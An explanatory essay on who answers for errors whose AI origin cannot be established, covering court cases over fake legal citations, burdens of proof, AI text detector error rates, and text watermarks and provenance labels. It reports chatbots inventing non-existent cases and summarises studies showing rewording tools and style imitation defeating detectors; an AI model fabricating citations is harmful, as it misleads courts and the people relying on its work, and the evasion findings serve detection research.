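# Who answers for an error when no one can show whether AI made it

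## Why the origin of an error can stay unknown

People use generative AI to help write court filings, student essays, research papers and business reports. Some of this writing contains errors, and an error seldom carries any sign of where it came from. Whether AI produced it can matter a lot to the judge, teacher, editor or customer who finds it, because a rule may forbid AI, set a heavier penalty for hiding its use, or make the seller of the system pay for the damage. Often the available evidence cannot show whether AI produced a given output or error, a situation called undetermined origin. Engineers have built detectors, watermarks and logging systems to make it less common, but courts, universities, publishers and legislators have still had to write rules for cases where those tools cannot determine the origin.

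For example, a lawyer might sign a brief that cites a judgment by name, year and page number when no such judgment exists. This could happen in at least four ways. The lawyer may have mistyped the citation of a real case. Somebody may have made the case up. The lawyer may have asked a chatbot for a supporting case and pasted in the answer without checking it, which makes it a hallucinated citation, meaning a citation that a language model generated to a work that does not exist. Or a junior colleague may have secretly done the same, and the lawyer signed the draft believing that a person had researched it. A typing error tends to resemble the citation of a real case, with a digit or a letter wrong. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim of typing errors partly because there was no such match. The other three causes can produce exactly the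 same citation.

In the High Court of Justice's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a junior barrister had signed legal grounds for a man seeking temporary housing from a London council. The grounds cited five cases that do not exist, one of them under the reference number of a dispute about a charity's business rates. At a first hearing in April 2025, the barrister said that she kept copies of cases in a box and had dragged the citation across from her own list. The judge, Mr Justice Ritchie, rejected this because nobody can photocopy a case that does not exist. Another lawyer at the hearing suggested that AI was the source. Iain Gould's *Judgment Daze* (2025) reproduces the passage in which Ritchie declined to make a finding on that, because the barrister had not given sworn evidence or been cross-examined.

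She then changed her account, saying that she had meant a real case from Birmingham but had given it the wrong name. She denied using AI for research. On the evening before the second hearing, she added that she might have relied on AI-written summaries in ordinary web searches without realising what they were, though her side offered no evidence that the false cases had come from there. The two judges at that hearing thought that she had either invented the citations deliberately or used AI and was now falsely denying it, but they did not decide which.

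### Four obstacles, and what would remove them

The simplest reason an error's origin can stay unknown is that nobody kept a record. After the first Ayinde hearing, a senior colleague advised the barrister to delete her list of cases and use a recognised legal search engine instead. She took the advice, so the second court could not examine the one document that might have shown where the citations came from. Sometimes the person who relied on the false material never had such a record. In an earlier tax appeal, which the High Court of Justice summarises, a taxpayer presented nine fake tribunal decisions that a friend in a solicitor's office had supplied. When the tribunal asked whether AI had generated them, she could say only that it was "possible". Testimony can fill part of such a gap, but it cannot restore a draft that no one saved, so the remedy is for people to keep their drafts and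 notes before a dispute arises.

In other cases the record exists but one party withholds it. In *Olsen v Finansiel Stabilitet* (2025), two litigants without lawyers relied on a summary of a Court of Appeal decision that does not exist, and said that their "extensive legal network" had provided it. The judge could not compel them to name the supplier. Lawyers' confidentiality can have the same effect. In *Ayinde*, a paralegal sent the council an evasive email, and at the first hearing she appeared to have written it. Once the lawyers and their client's side gave up confidentiality, internal notes showed that the barrister had drafted it, and the High Court of Justice cleared the paralegal of any fault. More evidence does resolve this kind of uncertainty, if someone has the power to demand it or a reason to volunteer it.

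A third difficulty is that the finished text can look the same whether a person or a machine composed it. In *Ayinde*, the court remarked on the formulaic prose and on the American spelling "emphasized", which the barrister did not use in her letters. In *Olsen*, the judge thought that the false summary read like the work of a lawyer whose first language was not English. Both observations were sensible, but neither settled the origin. Software that classifies a text by its wording relies on similar clues, and it sometimes mistakes human writing for machine writing and the reverse. A case name and number give it very little to classify, and studying them more closely adds almost nothing. Better evidence has to come from drafts or from a signal that the system's maker planted in the output beforehand.

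The remaining obstacle is harder because even a complete record might not remove it. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, call it "unmappability", meaning that it is practically impossible to reliably assign particular elements of an output to the person or the machine. Their main example is a research agent, a system that searches the web in many steps and writes a report. The user sets the topic. The system picks the sources and the structure, and widens its search based on the user's habits, such as a preference for peer-reviewed articles or earlier questions about comparative law. The user reads the report and frames the next request in its terms. They argue that even a perfect log of the session would list the inputs and outputs in order without showing whose idea a given passage was.

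This argument seems too strong for an invented citation, because a log would normally show where the false case first appeared and who or what wrote it. It is stronger for errors spread through a piece of reasoning. The Ayinde grounds also misstated a housing statute, treating a power the council may use as a duty it must perform. Suppose a lawyer half-believes this, asks a chatbot for support, receives a firmer version of the same mistake, and tidies the wording. Everyone could read the whole transcript and still disagree about who made the error. Mukherjee and Chang themselves hope that statistical analysis of logs could estimate how much of a work the human prompts explain. That would give a court a share for each contributor, which is useful for some purposes, but it would not identify one culprit.

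### What the law does with a doubt that remains

Courts faced unresolvable facts long before AI, and they handle them through the burden of proof, which is the duty to establish a disputed fact. The burden decides who loses when the fact stays unknown. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* gives the basic case, in which a claimant who bears the burden loses if nobody produces any evidence. In the House of Lords decision *In re B (Children)* (2008), Lord Hoffmann described a system with only two values, 0 and 1, and wrote, "There is no room for a finding that it might have happened." If the party with the burden fails to prove the fact, the court treats it as not having happened. The same evidence about the same citation can therefore lead to opposite results, because an undetermined origin counts as no AI use if the accuser must prove AI use, and as AI use if the author must disprove it.

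In *Rhesa Shipping Co SA v Edmonds (The Popi M)*, a 1985 case about a ship that sank because of a hole in its hull, the House of Lords warned judges against settling for the least improbable explanation. The trial judge had thought he had to choose between two explanations that he found improbable or close to impossible. He could instead have said that the evidence left him in doubt and that the shipowners, who bore the burden of proof, had not proved their case. The Court of Appeal held in *Ide v ATB Sales Ltd and Another* (2008) that a judge may choose the most probable of several causes if the list is complete and that cause is not itself improbable.

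Suppose a judge thinks there is a 10% chance that the citation came from a typing slip, a 20% chance that a person made it up, a 40% chance that it came from the signer's own chatbot use and a 30% chance that it came from a junior's secret chatbot use. No single explanation is more likely than not, but the chance that AI was involved is 70%. The judge can therefore conclude that AI probably produced the citation without knowing who used it.

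In a 2018 judgment about a cargo of coffee, Lord Sumption observed that courts very rarely decide facts on the burden of proof alone, because the trial judge can usually find some persuasive evidence to settle the question. Courts have witnesses and cross-examination to help them, but a university panel or a journal editor may have only the text and a denial, so the burden of proof probably decides more of their cases.

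The standard of proof is how strongly a party must show a fact. Chief Justice Burger (1979), in *Addington v. Texas*, a US Supreme Court case about committing a man to a mental hospital, set out three levels:

- More likely than not (lawyers also say "preponderance of the evidence" or "balance of probabilities") governs the ordinary dispute over money.
- Clear and convincing evidence is an intermediate level, which some American courts require for allegations such as fraud, where a wrong finding would damage a reputation.
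- Proof beyond reasonable doubt governs criminal cases.

English civil courts apply only the lowest standard of proof, however serious the allegation, according to *In re B (Children)*. But contempt of court must be proved to the criminal standard. In *Olsen*, the judge reluctantly decided not to pursue contempt because he doubted that any judge could be sure the litigants knew their case summary was a fake.

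A presumption is a rule that treats a fact as true until the other side disproves it. It shifts the burden of proof without adding evidence. Mukherjee and Chang propose one for copyright that would apply when the people behind a work kept reasonable records but these cannot separate human from machine contributions. The law would then presume a human author until someone brought clear evidence that a machine generated the work entirely on its own.

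Liability rules also differ in whether they require fault. Under a fault rule, a person answers only for carelessness or something worse, and judging that may require knowing what the person did. At the first Ayinde hearing, Ritchie was sure that the barrister's conduct was improper and unreasonable, but unsure whether it was negligent, because in his view that depended on whether she had taken the text from AI and failed to check it. Under strict liability, a person answers for the harm however careful they were. A no-fault scheme goes further and pays victims from a fund, as the US programme for vaccine injuries does. Mukherjee and Chang favour both for harm in which AI had a part, so that victims need not prove a chain of causes that no one can trace. Strict liability works best against the organisation that deployed the whole process, because a chatbot's maker could still reply that the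 chatbot never wrote the offending sentence.

### Three questions that rules have to settle

Anyone writing rules for such errors has to decide how to determine whether there was an error, who answers for it, and whether the consequence depends on how someone made or concealed it.

A reader can check whether a cited case exists without knowing whether AI produced the citation. The council's lawyers in Ayinde searched for the five cases and did not find them. But some accusations involve no such error. If a student's essay is accurate and well argued, and the only complaint is that a chatbot wrote it, the charge depends entirely on how the student produced the essay.

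A rule can also settle who answers for an error without establishing its origin, by tying responsibility to a role such as signing the document. Such an origin-neutral rule applies whether a person or an AI produced the error. Ritchie wrote, "I am not in a position to determine whether she did use AI", and still ordered the barrister and the law centre that had instructed her to pay the council £2,000 each. Family courts offer a parallel in *S-B (Children)* (2009), where either the mother or the father had injured a baby. The UK Supreme Court held that a judge need not decide which, as long as the harm is attributable to someone who had care of the child, though the judge should name the person if the evidence allows it. The parallel is limited because those proceedings protect children and do not punish parents. The court also refused to treat the mere possibility that the mother was responsible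 as proof of a danger to her second child. Rule-makers can still choose to make responsibility depend on the origin, as they do when they let a victim sue the developer of an AI system.

If the consequence of an error depends on whether AI was used, the error's origin always has to be established. Some rules apply, or impose a heavier penalty, only if AI was used, and a penalty for concealing AI use requires proof that AI was used. Partial knowledge is occasionally enough. In Ayinde, both remaining possibilities would have amounted to contempt, so the High Court of Justice could hold that the threshold for contempt proceedings had been met without deciding between them. It then declined to start proceedings, in part because summary proceedings could not easily resolve the disputed facts.

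A decision-maker who has to rule on AI use can punish someone who did not use AI or let concealed use pass. For Burger, a standard of proof serves to allocate the risk of error between the parties. Let *p* be the probability that the accused person used AI, *W* the harm done by a wrongful punishment and *C* the harm done when concealed use goes unpunished. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *W* from punishing and *p* × *C* from acquitting, so punishing does less expected harm only when *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *C*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half, which is the ordinary civil standard. If a wrongful punishment is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%. Real tribunals do not calculate like this, and Burger conceded that no directly relevant studies showed how jurors understood the different standards. But the trade-off exists without the calculation, because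 with the same evidence, a panel that raises its threshold to protect innocent students will let more concealed use pass.

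## What detectors can infer from a finished text

A panel deciding whether to punish hidden AI use needs to estimate *p*, the probability that the accused person used AI. Often it has only the finished text, so it uses an AI text detector, a program that labels a text as human-written or AI-written from its wording alone. Detectors have improved a lot since 2023. The best commercial ones now very rarely flag human writing, but they can still miss a good deal of AI writing. Even a correct label does not show who made a particular error.

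### From words to a verdict

A detector usually starts by splitting the document into windows, because its model can process only a limited amount of text at a time. Zheng (2026), in *Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?*, gives the usual limit as 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), or somewhat under 400 English words.

The detector then gives each window a score, often between 0 and 1, with higher scores for text that looks more like AI output. The simplest method measures how predictable the text is. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a detector can run the finished text through a model and average the probabilities of the words that actually occur. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) includes a detector of this kind, which treats a high average as a sign of AI. Pangram, a commercial detector,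 uses a neural network trained on human texts and on AI texts that closely match them. The network learns from these examples which features separate the two groups, without being given a list of features to look for.

Next the detector combines the window scores into one document score, *s*, for example by averaging them, and flags the document if *s* is at or above a threshold, τ. The threshold determines both the detection rate, β = Pr(*s* ≥ τ | AI), which is the probability of flagging an AI-written text, and the false-positive rate, α = Pr(*s* ≥ τ | human), which is the probability of flagging a human-written one. Raising the threshold lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged, so anyone who wants fewer false accusations has to accept more undetected AI text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), which compares four detectors, suggests that an institution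 first set the highest false-positive rate it will tolerate and then adjust each detector's threshold to stay under that cap.

A score of "98% AI-generated" may measure something other than the chance that AI wrote the essay, which is how a teacher would naturally read it. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) lists other things the number might be, such as the share of sentences that look like AI, a rank within a reference collection, or a raw score rescaled to resemble a probability. Turnitin, which many universities use to check student essays, estimates how much of a submission AI produced, so a score of 30% means it attributes about a third of the text to AI. Averaging also loses information. Three equal sections that score 0.90, 0.03 and 0.03 average 0.32, as do three that each score 0.32, but only the first pattern suggests a pasted passage. A low score does not always mean a low chance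 of AI either. In Jabarian and Imas's test of Pangram, the threshold that best separated human from AI restaurant reviews was 0.002, so a review that scored 1% counted as AI-written.

### How many accusations are correct

Makers test a detector on texts whose origin they know, and they report how often it flags each kind. A panel has the opposite problem. It knows that the detector flagged the text and wants to know the origin. Bayes' theorem converts one into the other. If *b* is the base rate, meaning the share of AI-written items among all the items tested, the probability that a flagged text is AI-written is

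*p* = *b*β / (*b*β + (1 − *b*)α)

The probability that AI wrote a flagged text is the share of all texts that AI wrote and the detector flags, divided by the share of all texts that the detector flags. The second share includes the human texts that it flags by mistake.

Suppose a university tests 10,000 essays, AI wrote 10% of them, and the detector has a detection rate of 80%. It flags 800 of the 1,000 AI essays. With a false-positive rate of 1% it also flags 90 of the 9,000 human essays, so 800 of 890 accusations, or about 90%, are correct. With a false-positive rate of 7.5% it flags 675 human essays, and only about 54% of accusations are correct. If AI wrote just 2% of the essays, both figures get much worse:

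| Base rate | False-positive rate | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 800 | 90 | 90% |
| 10% | 7.5% | 800 | 675 | 54% |
| 2% | 1% | 160 | 98 | 62% |
| 2% | 7.5% | 160 | 735 | 18% |

A panel that thinks a wrongful punishment is nine times as bad as a missed offence would need to be at least 90% sure of guilt before punishing a student. None of the four cases reaches that threshold, though the highest comes to 89.9%. Three of them would meet the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not", including the one in which 675 of the 1,475 accused students did nothing wrong.

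Panels rarely know the base rate, and it varies widely. For *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), Isley, Gaebler and Goel ran GPTZero, another commercial detector, over nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. It flagged 29% of the 2025 essays, although the programme prohibited AI and required applicants to sign a statement about it. With a base rate of 30%, even the detector that wrongly flags 7.5% of human essays would be right in about 82% of accusations. The same score on the same essay is therefore stronger evidence against its author if more of the other students cheat. This is statistically sound, but a student could fairly object to it at a hearing.

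### Why some error is unavoidable

Any detector that works from the text alone will make mistakes if some texts could have come from either source. The total variation distance measures how far apart two sources are. For a human source *H* and a machine source *M*, it is the largest gap between the probabilities that they assign to the same set of texts:

TV(*H*, *M*) = the maximum, over all sets *A* of texts, of |*H*(*A*) − *M*(*A*)|

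The distance is 0 if the two sources produce every text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both. Now take *A* to be the set of all texts that a particular detector flags. The machine source produces a text in that set with probability β, and the human source does so with probability α. The gap between them cannot exceed the largest possible gap, so

β − α ≤ TV(*H*, *M*)

Any detector's detection rate therefore exceeds its false-positive rate by at most the total variation distance (TV). If the distance is 0.9, a detector that flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 91% of AI texts. Schnell gives the matching result for average error. When the two sources are equally common, no detector can get below ½(1 − TV), which is 5% in this example. More text cannot make the best possible detector worse, because it could ignore the addition, but the error may not shrink to zero.

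This calculation treats human writing as one known source. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, objects that a university receives one essay from one student and generally does not know how that student writes. There is a separate human source for each writer, and some writers may be much closer to the machine than others. Let π be the share of students whose writing lies within a distance δ of AI output. For each of them, the bound above makes the false-positive rate at least β − δ. Even if the detector never flags anybody else by mistake, the average false-positive rate over all students is at least

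π(β − δ)

In Garland's example, 10% of students write within a distance of 0.05 of AI output, and the detector catches 80% of AI essays. The average false-positive rate is then at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 7.5%, the higher rate in the table above. Among 10,000 honest essays, that would mean at least 750 false accusations.

The same inequality limits a detector when a university requires a false-positive rate of at most 1% for every student. If the closest student's writing is at a distance of 0.05 from AI output, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays. The inequality also applies to groups, such as students writing in a second language. A group's average false-positive rate is at least the share of AI essays the detector catches minus the distance between the group's pooled writing and AI output. Even a detector with no design fault can therefore be unfair to a group whose writing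 is close to AI output.

The mathematics is simple, as Garland acknowledges, and the dispute is over the size of π. Garland calls the inputs illustrative. They produce false-positive rates about as high as some earlier studies reported, but nobody has measured π or δ directly. Garland considers an overlap of 5% to 20% plausible at a diverse university, partly because detectors in 2023 flagged so many non-native writers. That seems a weak reason, because a crude detector can flag people whose writing a better one would easily distinguish from a machine's.

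### How often detectors flag human writing

The cleanest way to measure false positives is to run a detector on text written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when hardly anyone could have used AI to write it. Several teams did this with Pangram and GPTZero. Jabarian and Imas used news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés. Epoch AI, a research group, ran the June 2026 versions of the detectors on passages of about 500 words by 99 established bloggers, short-fiction authors and scientists. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used abstracts from 2013 to 2015 in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, used abstracts from the journal PNAS. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) includes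 a smaller check on texts from a public benchmark. Isley and colleagues used the material closest to a real dispute, essays that applicants submitted from 2020 to 2022.

| Test | Human texts | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas (threshold 0.5) | 1,992 passages | 0% | 0.7% |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages | 0% | 0% |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts | 0% | 0% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 texts | 0% | 0% |
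| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 abstracts | 0.02% | not tested |
| Isley and colleagues | three years of applicants | 0.3% of applicants | 0.8% of applicants |

A detector that makes no false flags in a small sample may still have a true rate somewhat above zero. With no flags among 200 texts, the rate could be as high as about 1.5%. With none among 495, it could be about 0.6%, or more in Epoch AI's case because each author contributed five passages. Nakajima and Mizuno's sample is large enough to put Pangram's rate on PNAS abstracts below about 0.11%. The rates for applicants are higher than those for single essays because each applicant submitted at least five, and each essay is another chance of a false flag. If flags are independent, a student who hands in forty essays over a degree has about a 4% chance of at least one false flag at a rate of 0.1% per essay, and about a 33% chance at 1%.

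These measurements also limit Garland's unknown π, because the formula implies that π is at most α / (β − δ). In each of the three years, Pangram flagged about 0.1% or fewer of the pre-ChatGPT admissions essays. If it catches 80% of AI-written admissions essays, and δ is again 0.05, then at most about one applicant in 750 wrote that much like a machine, compared with one in ten in Garland's example. This limit depends on the assumed 80%, which Isley and colleagues could not measure because nobody knows which of the recent essays AI wrote. A model that writes more like people would lower that rate and raise the limit on π. Still, an overlap of 10% looks far too high for essays of this kind.

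The false positive rate could be higher for other kinds of writing. Published abstracts have been through editors, and admissions essays are personal, but a task such as "summarise this article in 500 words" leaves students and machines less room to differ, as Garland points out. Garland sensibly advises universities to test a detector before using it, on essays they know people wrote, separately for each type of assignment and each large group of students.

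### Non-native writers and the effect of style

Much of the distrust of detectors goes back to a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues, which Schnell summarises. They ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English test. The average false-positive rate was 61.3%, and 89 of the 91 essays were flagged by at least one detector. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, so AI help made the essays look more human to the detectors. The false positives came largely from the predictability measure that several early detectors used. People writing in a second language tend to choose common words and familiar constructions, and a language model assigns those a high probability.

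That result applies to the tools of 2023. Isley and colleagues found no sign of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants, or for applicants who had taken the TOEFL or IELTS English tests. Jiang and colleagues, whose work Schnell presents alongside Liang's, built their own detectors for essays from the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, and also found no disadvantage for non-native writers.

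Older methods remain freely available, though, and some are terrible. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 public detectors on 135,389 pairs of documents from an editing company, Wordvice. Each pair held a manuscript by a non-native academic and a version corrected by a professional editor. On the unedited manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100% across detectors. The four detectors that rely on simple word statistics flagged nearly every manuscript, probably more because of where their thresholds were set than because of how the academics wrote.

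The paired design also isolates the effect of style, because the author and the ideas stay the same while the wording changes. After editing, the false-positive rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6% for the detector MAGE but rose from 25.2% to 31.6% for Fast-DetectGPT. For 7 of the 13 detectors, the change in scores was large enough to matter by the usual conventions. Hiring a human editor can therefore raise or lower the risk of an accusation, depending on which detector the university uses.

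Park and colleagues did not test Pangram, GPTZero or Turnitin, so their worst figures do not apply to the tools that institutions mostly buy. A low false-positive rate is also not enough to recommend a free tool. Binoculars flagged almost none of the manuscripts that Park and colleagues tested, but when Nakajima and Mizuno tried it on scientific abstracts, it was one of four public detectors that missed more than two-thirds of the AI text from every model.

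### How much AI writing detectors miss

Detectors do best on long passages that a model wrote from beginning to end in answer to a plain request. Epoch AI tested commercial detectors on 297 such passages. Pangram missed none, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two. In Jabarian and Imas's comparison, with a fixed threshold of 0.5, Pangram missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the text from four leading models of 2025. If a detector caught 97% of AI essays and flagged 0.1% of human ones, about 95% of the essays it flagged would be AI-written, even if AI wrote only 2% of all the essays.

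Human readers are much less reliable than good detectors. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate how likely each of 100 essays was to be AI-written. The officers rated an essay that GPTZero labelled AI above one it labelled human about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So if a student generated the whole of a long essay, a flag from a good detector is strong evidence, and much stronger than a teacher's hunch about the prose.

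Some published accuracy figures are inflated. Jabarian and Imas tuned each detector's threshold on the same passages they then used to score it, to show each at its best. Originality.ai missed at most 4.4% of the Claude Opus 4 passages in any genre with tuned thresholds, but 37% of them with the threshold at 0.5. Their sample is also too small to test their strictest cap, a false-positive rate of 0.01%, because 0.01% of 1,992 passages is about a fifth of one passage.

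A disputed error is often a single sentence or less, and detectors tend to be less reliable on short text. In one test, Pangram's false-positive rate on passages of under 50 words reached 2.5% for restaurant reviews. GPTZero missed 5% of the Amazon reviews written by Claude Opus 4 but 12% of the very short ones, and Originality.ai returned an error for some passages because they were too short. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Turnitin's stated false-positive rate is below 1% for whole documents but below 4% for single sentences.

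Many people use AI for part of a text, and there is no settled label for the result. Lucky Atamhenwan of Central Queensland University ran 81 essays through Turnitin, some wholly human, some wholly AI and some in between, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026). Turnitin flagged none of the wholly human essays. It often overestimated the AI share when AI had written 15% to 40% of the words, and consistently underestimated it when AI had written 70% or more. Josh Johnston, the company's vice-president of AI, replied that Turnitin does not report estimates under 20% and accepts missing some AI text to avoid unfounded accusations.

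Pangram and GPTZero can also label a text "mixed", but that label is less trustworthy than a plain "AI" label. When Isley and colleagues counted Pangram's "mixed" labels as AI, the share of pre-ChatGPT applicants with at least one flagged essay rose from under 1% to between 6% and 12%, depending on the year.

Karr and colleagues tested lighter AI help by asking Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of real abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished versions of older abstracts and 80% of those of recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The researchers regard this as a danger to honest writers who use AI only for their English. But the model reworded those abstracts, so the flags were correct about the wording. They are unfair only under a rule that allows AI polishing and forbids AI drafting. Such a rule needs a tool that can tell the two apart, and Pangram flagged most abstracts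 of both kinds, including about 97% of those the model wrote from scratch. For peer reviews, *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

The same team ran the detectors on recent abstracts as published. Pangram flagged 27% of those in theology and 2% of those in chemistry. Karr and colleagues suspect that long and academic words raise the scores, and they found a correlation. But neither detector flagged any abstract from 2013 to 2015, in theology or any other field, so vocabulary alone does not explain the flags on recent work, and some of the theologians had probably used AI.

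Software that rewords AI text to sound human can defeat a detector, and so can a patient person rewording it by hand. How often this works depends on the tool and the detector. When Jabarian and Imas tested one such tool in 2025, Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories. Karr and colleagues tried a different tool in 2026, and Pangram and GPTZero each flagged fewer than 4% of the reworded AI texts. Epoch AI instead asked models to imitate a particular author's style, without rewriting the output, and the three detectors it tested missed 10% to 18% of the passages, with scientific writing the hardest to detect. Rules that rely on detectors will therefore tend to catch people who didn't try to hide their use of AI, some of whom may have thought it was allowed.

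Detectors are trained on the output of existing models and can miss text from newer ones. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite 4,000 PNAS abstracts, and trained their own detectors on the results. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier models usually recognised text from the next one, but they caught only 26.6% of the abstracts rewritten by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 3.8% of those rewritten by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, whose vocabulary differed most from that of its predecessor. Running 23 specialised detectors together caught nearly all the AI text but flagged about one in eight human abstracts, because each detector added its own false positives. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's.

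Pudasaini and colleagues found a similar weakness when the type of writing changes. Their models scored well on two public benchmarks but did much worse on text from other collections. The features that mattered most also differed between the benchmarks, one of which drew its human texts largely from fiction and the other from sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit. A detector can learn to recognise the kinds of text labelled "human" in its training data rather than human authorship itself. The models were fairly simple, using 30 measurable features of language, so the result does not transfer directly to commercial products.

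Pangram, which the AI conference NeurIPS used to screen submissions in 2026, also varied widely in how much AI text it missed. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, version 3.3.2 missed 6.5% of the abstracts that GPT-5 had rewritten and 79.8% of those that Muse-Glimmer had rewritten. The same version caught all 297 passages that models wrote from plain requests in Epoch AI's test. The two tests used partly different models, but the task probably matters too, because a model has much less freedom when rewriting a scientist's abstract than when writing 500 new words. Pangram's makers retired version 3.3.2 at the end of September 2026, so a current version may do better.

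A detector can miss most AI text and still be right nearly every time it flags something. On Muse-Glimmer, Pangram had a detection rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 0.02%. If AI wrote 1,000 of 10,000 abstracts, a detector with those rates would flag about 200 AI abstracts and 2 human ones, so 99% of its flags would be correct. But about 8% of the unflagged abstracts would still be AI-written, compared with 10% of the full set. A flag from this detector is therefore strong evidence of AI writing, while a clean report does little to clear an accused author.

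### From "AI wrote this" to "AI caused this error"

Schnell distinguishes four claims: that a text resembles AI output, that AI produced it, that a particular person used AI, and that this person broke a rule. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a detector can help with the first two at most. Even if a detector's result about the wording were certain, a student's friend might have generated the essay, or the rule might have allowed what the student did.

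Even a good detector may not show where an error came from. Suppose it flags every window of a ten-page brief as AI-written, and page six cites a case that does not exist. The lawyer may have written the argument by hand, including the invented case, and then asked a chatbot to tidy the prose. The detector would be right that AI produced the wording, but the error would be the lawyer's. In another brief, the lawyer may have asked a chatbot for a supporting case and written the paragraph around it unaided. The detector would correctly label that paragraph human, even though the chatbot invented the case. The citation is too short to score separately.

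Suppose a detector's flag makes it 95% likely that AI wrote a passage citing a false case, and there is an even chance that an AI writing such a passage took the case from the lawyer's notes. The probability that AI both wrote the passage and invented the case is then 47.5%. AI could also have supplied the case for a passage a person wrote, but that possibility adds at most 5 percentage points. A party that must prove that AI more likely than not caused the error could still lose, even though AI very likely wrote the passage.

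## What watermarks and provenance labels can prove

A watermark is a signal that the maker of an AI system deliberately puts in its output so that someone can check the origin later. A provenance label is a signed record, attached to a file, of the tools that produced it. When present, either can be much stronger evidence than the score of a detector, which relies on unintended features of AI writing. A missing watermark or label is weak evidence, and even a valid one rarely shows where a particular error came from.

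### How a text watermark works

Before a language model draws its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Most text watermarks use or resemble a scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, according to *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026). It works in three steps:

1. Before each new token, the system feeds a secret key and the last few tokens into a function that splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The split looks random to anyone without the key, and it changes as the preceding tokens change.
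2. The system adds a fixed amount to the score of every green token, so it picks green tokens more often than it otherwise would. Red tokens remain possible, which lets the model still write a name or number that it needs.
3. Later, a checker with the same key goes through a text, rebuilds the lists at each position and counts the green tokens.

*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) gives the usual test. Let *T* be the number of tokens, γ the share of the vocabulary on the green list, and *G* the number of green tokens in the text. Someone who writes without the key should hit about γ*T* green tokens by luck, and the typical deviation from that number is √(*T*γ(1 − γ)). The checker computes how many typical deviations the text lies above the expected count:

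*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green and the passage has 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. An unmarked passage should contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the checker counts 100, which is 50 more than expected, then *z* is 50 / 6.1, or about 8.2. The chance that an unmarked passage would contain so many is less than one in a trillion. A checker that flags every text with a *z* of at least 4 would flag a passage of this length if it had 75 or more green tokens. By the normal curve, about one unmarked text in 30,000 would have a *z* that high.

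These probabilities assume that each token is an independent draw, which isn't true of real text. When a passage repeats a phrase, the same preceding tokens produce the same green lists, so a token that is green by chance gets counted several times. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports more false positives in practice than the *z*-test predicts. Legal writing seems especially prone to this problem because it repeats names and stock formulas. A checker can reduce the problem by counting each repeated phrase once, but anyone using the result against a person should also ask how often the checker has flagged text known to be written by people.

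The test also needs a long enough passage from the marked system, as *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) explains. If half the tokens are green, 48 tokens are enough for a *z* of 4. A case citation might have only 16. If 8 of them are green, instead of the 4 expected without a watermark, *z* is only 2.3, and an unmarked citation would score at least that high about 2.7% of the time. In a brief with 40 citations that a person typed, there would be about a two-in-three chance that at least one did. The signal in a citation is probably weaker still, because the watermark hardly affects the choice of token when only one makes sense, as in the fixed parts of a reference. So although a checker can learn a lot about the page around a false citation, the test shows almost nothing about the citation itself.

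### Signed records for images and files

Image, audio, video and document files can carry metadata, which is information stored alongside the content. In the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) set out how AI companies can meet the European Union's marking rules, and they ask for metadata with a digital signature and a timestamp. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, reads parts of the Code as referring to C2PA, a standard from the industry group Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity.

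A program that generates an image writes a short record stating, for example, which system made the image and when. It computes a hash of the file, a short string that would change if anyone altered the file, and signs the record and the hash with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the holder of the private key signed the record and that the file has not changed since.

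A valid signature is strong evidence about the signer and the file, but as Schnell points out, it does not establish that the recorded history is true or complete. Suppose a consultant types a wrong sales figure into an AI tool and asks for a chart. The record correctly states that the tool generated the chart, but the error is the consultant's.

A more detailed record could sometimes show whether AI made the error. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage companies to note what kind of change a system made to existing content, such as removing an object. If a news photograph leaves out a person who was there, a signed entry showing that AI removed an object would be very good evidence of how the error happened. The Code makes this detail optional, though.

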